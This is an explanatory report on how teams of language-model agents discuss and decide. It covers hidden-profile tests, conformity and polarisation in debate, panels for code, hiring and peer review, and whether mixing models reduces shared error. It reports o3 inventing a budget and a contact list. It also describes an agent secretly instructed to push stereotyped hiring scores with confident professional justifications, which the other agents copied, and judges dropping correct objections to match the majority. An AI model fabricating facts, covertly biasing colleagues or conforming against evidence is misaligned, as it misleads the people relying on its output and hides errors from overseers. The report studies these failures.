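People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 13% to 39%, while people who had all the facts from the start scored 60%. So people fail in the same way as the agents, though the gap between divided and complete information was wider for GPT-4.1. Larger groups of agents generally gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven. But the researchers had only five to seven tasks for most group sizes, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

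Agents are also selective about which facts they share. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, let agents post an answer and at most one private clue in each round. Models that reason at length before answering tended to post clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to a different one. They used decisive evidence well once an agent shared it, but GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared it more often and gained more from discussion. Stasser and Titus described much the same bias in people.

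Anthropic ran a hidden-profile test on newer models in August 2026. Groups of four Claude agents discussed a hiring, investment or property decision with two options, then voted. The facts that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong option. Each model completed 400 episodes. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because discussion usually failed to overcome the shared facts. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

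Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better, whereas HiddenBench showed no reliable link between a model's ability and its groups' success. Such a link may be easier to see when comparing models from one company, but much of the improvement Anthropic found came from a single model, Mythos 5. Its results are good evidence that the weakness isn't permanent, but its groups still got about 15% of decisions wrong, when a single agent with all the facts would have got almost none wrong.

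### Why more trust is not enough

One obvious remedy is to make agents trust a lone colleague more. That would help the fact-checker who found 1935 in the parish records while four others reported 1953. It would also have helped o3 persuade the others that the contact list was real.

Suppose one agent disagrees with the rest of its team, and that in such cases the lone agent is right 40% of the time and the team is right otherwise. A team that always ignores the lone agent is right 60% of the time, and one that always gives way is right 40% of the time. If the team gives way at random with probability t, its accuracy is

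0.4t + 0.6(1 − t) = 0.6 − 0.2t.

Trusting lone agents more makes this team less accurate. If lone agents were right 60% of the time, more trust would help, but the team's accuracy could not exceed 60%. To do better, the team has to defer to the lone agent more often when that agent is right than when it is wrong. In the original case, where lone agents are right 40% of the time, a team that accepts 90% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones would be right 84% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84.

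The fact-checkers could do this by asking to see the page from the parish records. It is harder when agents have only a colleague's report, as in the hidden-profile tasks, where no agent can check the river directly.

Anthropic tested the opposite danger with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted an honest scout's report. As the lying increased, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 therefore did well both when it had to believe a lone colleague and when it had to doubt one, which a general rise or fall in trust could not explain.

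Anthropic argues that people manage the same tension through institutions as well as individual judgement. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and a reputation for lying hurts the person who has it. Agents mostly lack such institutions and often have no record of how reliable a colleague has been. A record may not be enough, however. The agents in the AI Village kept memories from one day to the next, and o3 had invented a budget before it invented the list.

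## How discussion narrows a team's views

A team's discussion usually runs in rounds. Each agent first answers alone. The software then shows every agent its own answer and the other agents' answers, often with a few sentences of reasoning, and asks it to answer again. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and then the software takes a vote or an average. If the charity ran its fact-checkers this way, the agent that found 1935 in the parish records might persuade the other four or give in to them, and either way the editor would receive five matching answers.

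### Conformity, polarisation and inertia

Ganesh and colleagues use three measures to describe what happens between rounds in teams whose agents give scores on a fixed scale. V(t) is the variance of the scores in round t, m(t) is their mean, and d(t) is the distance from that mean to the nearer end of the scale.

Conformity means that the scores bunch together:

V(t + 1) < V(t).

Polarisation means that the mean moves closer to an end of the scale:

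d(t + 1) < d(t).

Inertia means that the mean moves less with each round:

|m(t + 2) − m(t + 1)| < |m(t + 1) − m(t)|.

Suppose the charity's five agents score the flood report's readiness for publication from 1 to 10. The table lists their scores in the same order each time.

| Round | Scores | Mean | Variance | Distance to nearer end | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 3.60 | 4.0 | |
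| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7.6 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.2 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

This team shows all three patterns throughout, but a team can show one without the others. If two agents moved from 2 and 8 to 4 and 6, they would conform without polarising, because their mean would stay at 5.

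The agent that began with a 3 may have objected to the date of the flood. The numbers would be the same whether the team talked it out of a valid correction or corrected its misreading of the parish records. Inertia is particularly weak evidence of a problem, since a team that has found the right answer should also stop changing its mind.

### What agents lose without talking

A model that keeps rewriting its own answer may drift towards its default answer, so some of a team's convergence may not come from discussion. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) measured this drift separately in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* by pairing every group with a solo reference, in which the same agents started from the same first answers but then read only their own earlier text.

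Each run used 25 agents, all copies of one small open model from Meta, Mistral or Alibaba, and lasted ten rounds. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. These questions have no agreed right answer, so convergence could not mean that the agents had found it. Each agent's persona combined a job, such as nurse or shop owner, with a starting stance on a seven-point scale from strongly against (−1) to strongly for (+1). Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. In each round, each agent wrote two or three sentences of reasoning for others to read. A separate model then scored the stance in each text. In a large sample, 92.5% of its scores were within one step of a human reader's.

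The researchers tried three networks. In the fully connected network, every agent read the other 24. In the small-world network, agents sat in a ring and each read about six others, mostly its neighbours. In the block network, agents were split into two clusters and each read six or seven others, mostly from its own cluster.

| Condition | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
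|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Small-world network | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Block network | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Fully connected network | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended less varied than their solo reference in 98 of 108 runs. On average, variance fell by about 0.46 in the groups and 0.25 in the solo runs, so slightly more than half of the groups' fall would have happened without discussion.

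Almost all of the solo agents' loss of variance came between the first and second rounds, and after that their variance held steady. About two-thirds of the groups' loss came by the second round, but their views kept narrowing afterwards. Part of the solo agents' drop may come from the instructions, because only the first round told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance.

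Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to where they had started, and people discussing the same topics on Reddit ranged more widely. A single model that read only its own output narrowed in a similar way. Thirteen remedies, including mixing models from different families, did not reliably widen the range. At the highest randomness setting, one model's vocabulary grew 36-fold while its range of meaning shrank. None of these agents could get information from outside the conversation, so the results may not hold for fact-checkers that can search the web.

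### Moving to one side

The groups that Fadel and colleagues studied did not usually compromise. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents finished at the same extreme, either strongly for or strongly against. If agents had averaged what they read, these evenly divided groups would have ended near neutral.

The agents' views became more extreme in the groups, where their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, and more moderate in the solo runs, where it fell from 0.70 to 0.60. People also become more extreme in discussion, but typically when their group already leans one way, whereas these groups began without a lean.

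The outcome of a given discussion was hard to predict. The researchers ran each combination of model, topic and network three times with different random settings, and all three runs ended in the same kind of state for only 8 of the 36 combinations. Groups in the small-world network kept more variety than fully connected groups, but they also had far fewer links, so the comparison can't show whether the pattern of links made a difference. The difference in variety was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured it using the agents' self-declared stances.

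Disagreement rarely lasted. Only two runs ended with at least seven firm supporters on each side, although 13 of the 25 agents were told to favour information that supported their beliefs. Other experiments have kept camps apart more successfully. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites work in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless researchers induced confirmation bias, and another study in which thousands of agents formed their own networks and polarised.

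Some newer models change their positions much less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 political and social questions, using models that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Members ended with the option they had first chosen in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the mix of models. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when Qian told them to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when the instructions were hostile, but they seldom changed their answers.

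This is good evidence that convergence isn't inevitable, though better models may not be the only reason the committee members kept their answers. They were defending answers they had chosen, while the 25 agents were playing assigned roles, and two colleagues exert less pressure than 24. Some committees may also have agreed from the start, in which case keeping their answers preserved no variety.

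### Three ways to slow the loss

Fadel and colleagues also tested three changes to how their agents discussed a topic, including Private Anchor and Role-Grounding Reasoning. In Private Anchor, each agent writes a public answer and a private one that no other agent sees, and is instructed to rely on its own view. In Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent must begin with an observation from its everyday role and cannot give agreement as a reason.

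In Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate, the software removes names from the arguments, merges near-duplicates and brings back recent arguments from a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, once with each side's arguments first. Its stance changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. An agent whose stance hasn't changed for two rounds has to respond to a devil's advocate.

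| Strategy | Runs that kept more variance than the ordinary discussion | Average variance in round 10 | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | | 0.113 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor, public answers | 65 of 108 | 0.179 | 3.9 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 74 of 108 | 0.187 | 3.6 |
| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 84 of 108 | 0.226 | 4.0 |

The last column covers only the runs in which variance halved, but those were the large majority under every strategy. Each strategy delayed the loss of variance by about one round, which is useful only if the discussion stops before that loss occurs. None restored the average to the 0.324 that solo agents kept.

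Order-balanced debate seems to have reduced the loss of variety rather than just delaying it, since its advantage over ordinary discussion was as large in round ten as in round two. No group using it reached full consensus and only five runs counted as one-sided, while 53 runs without it fell into one of those two categories. However, the model that scored the agents' stances also helped decide when a stance could change, so the measurement was not independent of the procedure. The agents also became more moderate. Since nobody assessed the quality of their arguments, the procedure may have preserved variety by making agents less responsive to one another.

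### Code, job applicants and scientific papers

Most organisations use agents for practical work. Ganesh and colleagues had teams write code, screen job applicants and review scientific papers, over five rounds each. In most set-ups the variance of the scores fell by at least half, and the mean changed less than about a fifth as much between the last two rounds as between the first two. Polarisation was weaker, at up to half a point on the scale, and weakest in hiring. They compared later rounds with earlier ones but not with agents working alone, whose answers also drift, so discussion may not have caused all of the narrowing.

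For the coding task, one agent wrote programs and four reviewed them for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. The 280 tasks were designed to tempt models into writing insecure code. Discussion cut the overall rate of vulnerable programs by up to 50%. But some types of vulnerability became more common among the programs that reviewers considered ready to use (an average score of at least 3 out of 5). One of these types lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors to an address the attacker chooses. The writing agent kept reintroducing such flaws, and the reviewers grew more confident even when the flaws were present.

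Several of these blind spots appeared in models from different developers. An attacker who found one could therefore look for the same flaw in software from many unrelated companies. A team like this may still be worth using for its lower overall rate of flaws, but its approval is weak evidence that software is free of the types of flaw the team tends to miss.

The hiring test checked whether one biased agent could influence the others. Four agents scored 8,000 CVs, consisting of 40 versions of each of 200 originals. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that hinted at the applicant's gender and ethnicity. For two rounds, one agent had secret instructions to favour applicants according to stereotypes and to justify its scores confidently in purely professional terms. The other agents' scores soon showed the same bias.

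After two rounds the researchers removed the biased instructions, but the bias remained because the other agents had already adopted it. In further tests with one model, longer periods of influence left more bias, and influence in early rounds affected the final scores much more than the same influence in later rounds. This is stronger evidence of inertia than a shrinking change in the mean, because it shows that the panel resisted late influence that would have moved it earlier in the discussion.

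In the peer-review test, three reviewer agents discussed 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Another agent summarised their discussion, and another replied on behalf of the papers' authors. Average scores for different research fields moved further apart with each round, so a paper's field became a better predictor of its score. Different models favoured many of the same fields. Papers in some fields may have been better, so these differences don't prove that the reviewers were unfair.

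One of the two remedies Ganesh and colleagues tested was resampling, in which they repeated every discussion ten times with different random choices. Scores and code varied from run to run, but the same vulnerabilities, biases and gaps between fields recurred. Getting the same verdict from a repeated discussion is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

The other remedy was to mix models, but the same harms persisted. In two of the three tasks, models differed only between roles. In coding, the writing agent ran on one model and all four reviewers ran on another. In peer review, the author, the summariser and the reviewers used different models, but the three reviewers shared one. Only the hiring panel gave every evaluator a different model. The coding and peer-review results therefore show that using different models for different roles is not enough, but neither task tested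 a panel of reviewers running on different models.

### Seven judges become unanimous

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models first judged alone, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' anonymous verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. Shu could check the verdicts by running the code through a full set of tests.

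Before any discussion, the judges were unanimous on 39.5% of the code. After one round they were unanimous on 95.2%, and after three on 99.3%. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In the first round, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen. One judge that had correctly spotted a bug withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

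Shu then repeated the first round with less information, starting from the same initial verdicts on 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges saw before answering again | Share of unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before a second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| No colleagues, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

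About four-fifths of the rise in unanimity occurred without any contact between judges. A second look may have corrected careless first verdicts or pulled the models towards the same default answer. Showing judges their colleagues' reasoning as well as their verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points, so persuasion by argument explains little of the rise. Colleagues mainly influenced which way judges changed their verdicts. When judges were shown random verdicts, about 90% of the verdicts they changed still moved towards the majority of those shown.

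Discussion also made the panel's mistakes harder to detect. The majority was initially wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous, so an editor who relied on disagreement to find errors would have missed them all.

That disagreement had been a weak warning of error, however, because the judges also disagreed about most of the code that the majority judged correctly. The majority was wrong about 9% of the time when the vote was split and about 7% when it was unanimous. Close votes were a stronger warning. Among all 600 pieces of code in the original set, the majority was wrong on 35% of four-to-three votes and about 15% of the others.

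Close votes are also the only ones that a single new vote can change. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of a small set of software tests. Before discussion, this corrected the panel's verdict on two pieces of code, but after even one round it changed no verdicts. The benefit was small even before discussion, but a designer who wants to add an outside check gains by adding it before the judges talk.

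The main results cover only 291 of the 600 pieces of code, because the experiment dropped any piece for which a judge's reply contained no readable verdict. The judges had disagreed far more about the dropped pieces, so the remaining set was easier than the one the panel originally faced. One judge caused most of these failures. With that judge excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, and a smaller test on mathematics problems showed a similar jump.

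### Larger groups

In the jury theorem, adding voters makes the result more certain. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that adding agents can also make the result more certain when there is no right answer. They used a naming game in which software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and no rule requires the whole group to agree.

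Nearly all groups settled on one word, but not always the one that individual agents preferred. Some groups exaggerated their members' existing preference. Others strongly favoured one word even though their members had no preference at the start, and some reversed their members' preference. For example, a single agent running on Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

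The effect often grew with the size of the group. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o were initially neutral between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 essentially every time. Early luck can lead a small group to either word, but luck evens out in a large group, so the result depends on small tendencies in how the model responds to its memories. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

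To study such large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible set of memories, then simulated agents with those probabilities. The study shows that testing one agent or a small team may fail to predict what a large group will settle on. Because all the agents in a group used the same model and the game rewarded them for matching, the study can't show that agents tend to agree when doing other work.

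### Telling learning from copying

An agent learns from a discussion when it adopts an answer because the evidence for it is better, and copies when it would have adopted the answer whatever the evidence, just because others gave it. On questions with a right answer, researchers can begin to separate the two by counting how many wrong answers a discussion corrects and how many right answers it turns wrong. They also need to know which answers agents would have changed working alone, and whether reading colleagues' reasons had any effect beyond that of seeing their answers.

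*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes those comparisons in an experiment. Five GPT-4o agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions separately. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, each with one agent and one question.

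In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the agent had kept its answer when alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing the other agents' answers without their reasoning. This happened in 29% of the cases where the agent had kept its answer when alone. In a further 487 cases, the agent changed its answer only after it also saw the reasoning.

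| When the agent changed its answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing colleagues' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasoning too | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last row has the worst ratio of corrections to new errors, but it should have the best if reasoning mainly helped agents to learn. The comparison is somewhat biased against reasoning, because the row includes only agents that had already resisted changing twice. Still, an agent that changes its mind after reading an argument has not necessarily learned anything.

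Further tests suggest that whether an agent reaches the right answer depends heavily on how many of its colleagues have it. The researchers used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four colleagues were correct. The agent was then right 5.6% of the time when none of them were, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the main experiment, about half of the agents that settled on a wrong answer had no correct colleague, and only 11% had a correct majority among their colleagues.

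False reasons can also persuade agents. In another test, the researchers invented a colleague with a wrong answer and varied what it wrote, using cases in which agents seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone, 78% when it came with general text that didn't solve the problem, and 87% when it came with a plausible but wrong solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were harder to mislead, but a plausible wrong solution misled them more often than general text did.

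A good team has more right answers to lose. Let a be the share of agents that are right before a round, v the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong answer, and r the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right one. The share that are right afterwards is

a(1 − v) + (1 − a)r.

Suppose that 80% of agents start with the right answer. During discussion, 10% of the right agents switch to a wrong answer (v), and 30% of the wrong agents switch to the right one (r). Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though wrong agents are three times as likely to switch. At these rates, discussion raises accuracy only if fewer than r/(r + v), or 75%, of the agents are right at the start.

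*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how often agents abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones after discussion, in teams of ten small open models. The worst result came from Mistral's Ministral on mathematics problems. After reading the other agents' work, agents with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time, while agents with a wrong answer corrected it only 11% of the time. The team's vote was right on 21% of problems after discussion, compared with 48% when the agents revised their answers alone.

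Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had better rates on a set of hard science and logic questions, where its agents recovered 19% of the time and gave way 13% of the time. Discussion also raised the average share of agents on the most common answer from 82% to 90%. But the team's vote was right only 61% of the time, compared with 67% when the agents revised alone. On mathematics, this model did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading other agents' work on the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated solutions may have contained some useful arithmetic. These models are far weaker than today's leading ones, for which the losses may differ in size.

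Hao and colleagues found that individual agents could become more accurate without making the team more accurate. On the questions where agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after they reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read one another's reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time under both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading one another's reasoning corrected 107 majority votes and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more text. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier research that found debate was no more accurate than separate answers when the same method was used to combine the agents' answers.

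To reduce copying, Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a colleague's answer, then told the most likely 20% to think independently. Those agents made fewer harmful changes to their answers, but they seemed to make fewer helpful ones too, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The model predicted which agents were likely to change their answers, but not whether they would be right to do so. A team has to check the answer itself to find that out.

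## Whether mixing different models reduces shared error

An obvious way to stop five agents from making the same mistake is to run them on five different models. But only one of the five can be the best available, so variety usually means accepting some weaker members. One famous result suggests that variety can more than make up for this. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individual performers. Others have cited their result in arguments for democracy over rule by experts and in a US Supreme Court brief about diversity in the armed forces.

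### How a random team can win

Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest point on a ring. Each agent is a short list of step sizes. It looks ahead by its first step size, moves there if that point is higher, then tries its next step size from its current position. It cycles through the list until no step takes it higher. In a team, the agents take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher point. The score of an agent or a team is the average height it reaches over all possible starting points.

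A ring of six points is enough to show how this works. A step forward from point 6 leads back to point 1.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 10 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose each agent has two different step sizes between 1 and 3, which allows six agents. Agent (1, 2), starting at point 2, moves one step to point 3. It stops there, at a height of 80, because the points one and two steps ahead, 4 and 5, are both lower. If it starts at point 4 instead, a two-step move takes it straight to the top.

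| Agent | Average height reached |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 93.3 |
| (2, 1) | 93.3 |
| (1, 3) | 90.0 |
| (2, 3) | 88.3 |
| (3, 1) | 80.0 |
| (3, 2) | 76.7 |

The two best agents have the same step sizes, so both get stuck at point 3 and their team still averages 93.3. The two worst agents have all three step sizes between them, so together they reach the top from every starting point and average 100.

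The advantage is much smaller in the full simulation. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on rings of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100, using 1,320 agents that each had three step sizes between 1 and 12. Teams of nine random agents averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best agents. The random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 rings, so the advantage is small but reliable.

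### Thompson's objection

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It requires several conditions:

- No agent ever moves to a worse answer.
- No agent finds the best answer from every starting point.
- Wherever one agent gets stuck below the best answer, another can improve on it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.
- Several copies of an agent do no better together than one copy.

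Under these conditions, a large enough team chosen at random from a large enough pool will beat an equally large team of that pool's best performers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), found a mistake in how Hong and Page wrote the third condition. They required only that another agent could move to a different point, even if it was no higher. In her counterexample, the best agent gets stuck at either of two equally high points, and the other agents can only move between them. The theorem holds if no two points have the same height.

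Her main complaint was that the corrected theorem adds almost nothing to its assumptions, which already guarantee that all the agents together always succeed and that copies of the best agent sometimes fail. She illustrates this with six agents, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times almost certainly produces a team that includes all six agents. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 produces a team of 50 copies of the best agent. The random team wins because it contains every agent, including the best one. The theorem doesn't cover teams that contain only some of the six, and its comparison doesn't carry over to hiring, because an employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant.

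Thompson reproduced the simulation but attributed its result to randomness, which often improves algorithms. She argued that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should beat random ones. When she built teams with the highest possible diversity scores, they did worse than the typical random team.

Grim and colleagues have a good answer to this. Hong and Page's diversity score compares two lists position by position, so it treats (1, 2) and (2, 1) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different step sizes as possible, and these did significantly better than random teams. Daniel Singer, a member of the group, also defends diversity as the explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn dismisses all of Thompson's mathematical criticisms but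 finds her discussion of randomness valuable. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson and proves simpler versions of the theorem, without using probability, to show how little it contains.

Thompson's criticism seems to be right about the theorem but not the simulation. A varied team can outperform a more skilled one when its variety gives it more ways to get unstuck, but the proof doesn't show how often that is true of real teams.

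The simulation's results depend on the kind of problem. When heights are random, an agent that does best on one ring is likely to do poorly on the next, so the "best" agents are just the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar heights, agents that did well on one ring tended to do well on others, and teams of the best agents did slightly better than random teams. A wider choice of step sizes and larger teams each shifted the advantage back towards random teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

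### Which conditions language models meet

Teams of language models resemble Hong and Page's agents in some ways. No model is right about everything. Designers can make as many copies of a model as they like, which removes one of Thompson's objections. The best performers also tend to make similar mistakes, as Kim et al. and Goel et al. found.

The condition that agents never move to a worse answer is much harder to meet. Every agent on the ring can see which of two points is higher. A coding agent can make a similar comparison by running tests, but a fact-checker can't tell whether 1935 or 1953 is right just by looking at them. In ordinary discussion, agents often give up right answers for wrong ones.

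Unlike copies of a step list, copies of a language model may give different answers to the same question, and some will be better than others. A team of copies can therefore do better than a single copy, which the theorem rules out. Skill also carries over between questions, since a model that is good at one algebra problem is usually good at the next. This makes choosing models more like the case of the smoother rings, where teams of the best did well.

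The remaining doubt is whether some member can always improve on a wrong answer. That fails whenever every model in the team is wrong.

### How often 67 models fail together

Chen gave the same questions to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading systems of mid-2026. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions that require a written answer. No vote or router using these models could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on those problems.

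Chen also estimated how often this should happen from the correlation between pairs of models, assuming that one hidden factor raised or lowered every model's chance of error. The estimate was about 2.1%, and rose only to 2.3% when each pair had its own correlation. The observed rate matched the estimate for two models, but the gap widened as the team grew, and for all 67 models the observed rate was about two and a half times the estimate. One would expect this pattern if there are some questions that every model gets wrong. The observed rate is based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed.

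On multiple-choice science questions the result was quite different.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Perfect choice among models' answers | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

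To find out whether science was the reason, Chen removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers. On the 79 questions that could be compared, the models' average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and they now all missed the same 10 questions (12.7%).

Guessing probably explains much of the difference. A model that guesses at random has a one-in-four chance of being right on a question with four options. If ten models guess independently, the chance that all of them miss is only 5.6%, and with 50 it is below one in a million. At least one model is therefore nearly always right, but only by luck, and a judge can't tell the lucky guess from the others. The options may also help a model rule out answers or recognise one it wouldn't have produced itself. Language models graded the written answers, so some of the failures could be grading errors. Even so, a multiple-choice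 test on which the models never all failed is weak evidence that at least one will be right when they write their own answers.

### What a different model adds

Chen's correlations also suggest that mixing different models reduces shared error. On a hard multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro, the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for different models of roughly similar accuracy. Changing the company made much less difference. In a group of 15 models, the average correlation on the same test was 0.40 for two models from one company and 0.38 for two from different companies.

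Suppose the charity's editor uses a model that is wrong on 15% of yes-or-no questions, and accepts an answer only if a second opinion agrees. If the second opinion comes from the same model and the correlation between their errors is 0.80, about 13% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it comes from a different, equally accurate model and the correlation is 0.42, about 9% are wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, only 3% would be wrong. Using a different model is therefore worthwhile, but it gives less than half the reduction in error that independent models would.

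Turning the variety into better answers is also harder. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from the 15 models and had each trio vote. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on the hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix of questions.

The reason is that weaker models can outvote a better one. Say the best model is right with probability p, and votes on yes-or-no questions with two weaker models that are each right with probability q. If their errors are independent, the two weaker models correct the best one with probability (1 − p)q² and overrule it wrongly with probability p(1 − q)². The vote beats the best model only if

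(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p).

Suppose three models decide by majority vote and their errors are independent. If one is right 90% of the time (odds of nine to one), the other two must each be right at least 75% of the time (three to one), or the team will be less accurate than the best model alone. Shared errors make the vote less accurate. If the two weaker models always gave the same answer, they would win every vote, and the team would be only as accurate as they are.

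A router avoids this by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right, but that is hard to predict. Chen tested four routers on the easier mix, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. The most successful router closed about 9% of that gap, which could have been luck. Another sent every question to the best model, and the other two scored lower than that model alone. The text of a question apparently contains little information about which model will be right when the best one is wrong.

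Mixing did help when the models were closer in quality. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared three answers from different models with three from the best model. The mixed answers scored 2.7 points higher on average and were ahead in all 60 data splits Chen tried. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance. Chen treats this as support for mixing in one setting rather than as an established rule. That seems fair, particularly because models whose accuracy differs by more than 12 points are only loosely matched.

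### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

A team can also combine answers by writing a new one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged several models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers the question, and each model in the next layer reads all of those answers before writing its own. One model then merges the answers it receives into a final answer. Because this answer may differ from every member's, the ceiling on votes doesn't strictly apply.

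A system that combined only models anyone could download scored 65.1% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni at 57.5%. The score is the share of responses that a judge based on GPT-4 rates above a reference response, adjusted for length. One plausible explanation is that the system benefited from the models' different strengths.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested that conclusion by using one model instead of several. Its method, Self-MoA, asks the best model the same question several times and merges the answers. The test compared one answer from each of six models with six answers from the best of them, and the same model merged the answers in both cases. The mixed team scored 59.1% and Self-MoA scored 65.7%.

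The value of the mixed team depends heavily on what one compares it with.

| Comparison | Its score | Mixed team's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models, each answering once | 37.3% | +21.8 points |
| Best of the six models, answering once | 53.1% | +6.0 points |
| Six merged answers from the best model | 65.7% | −6.6 points |

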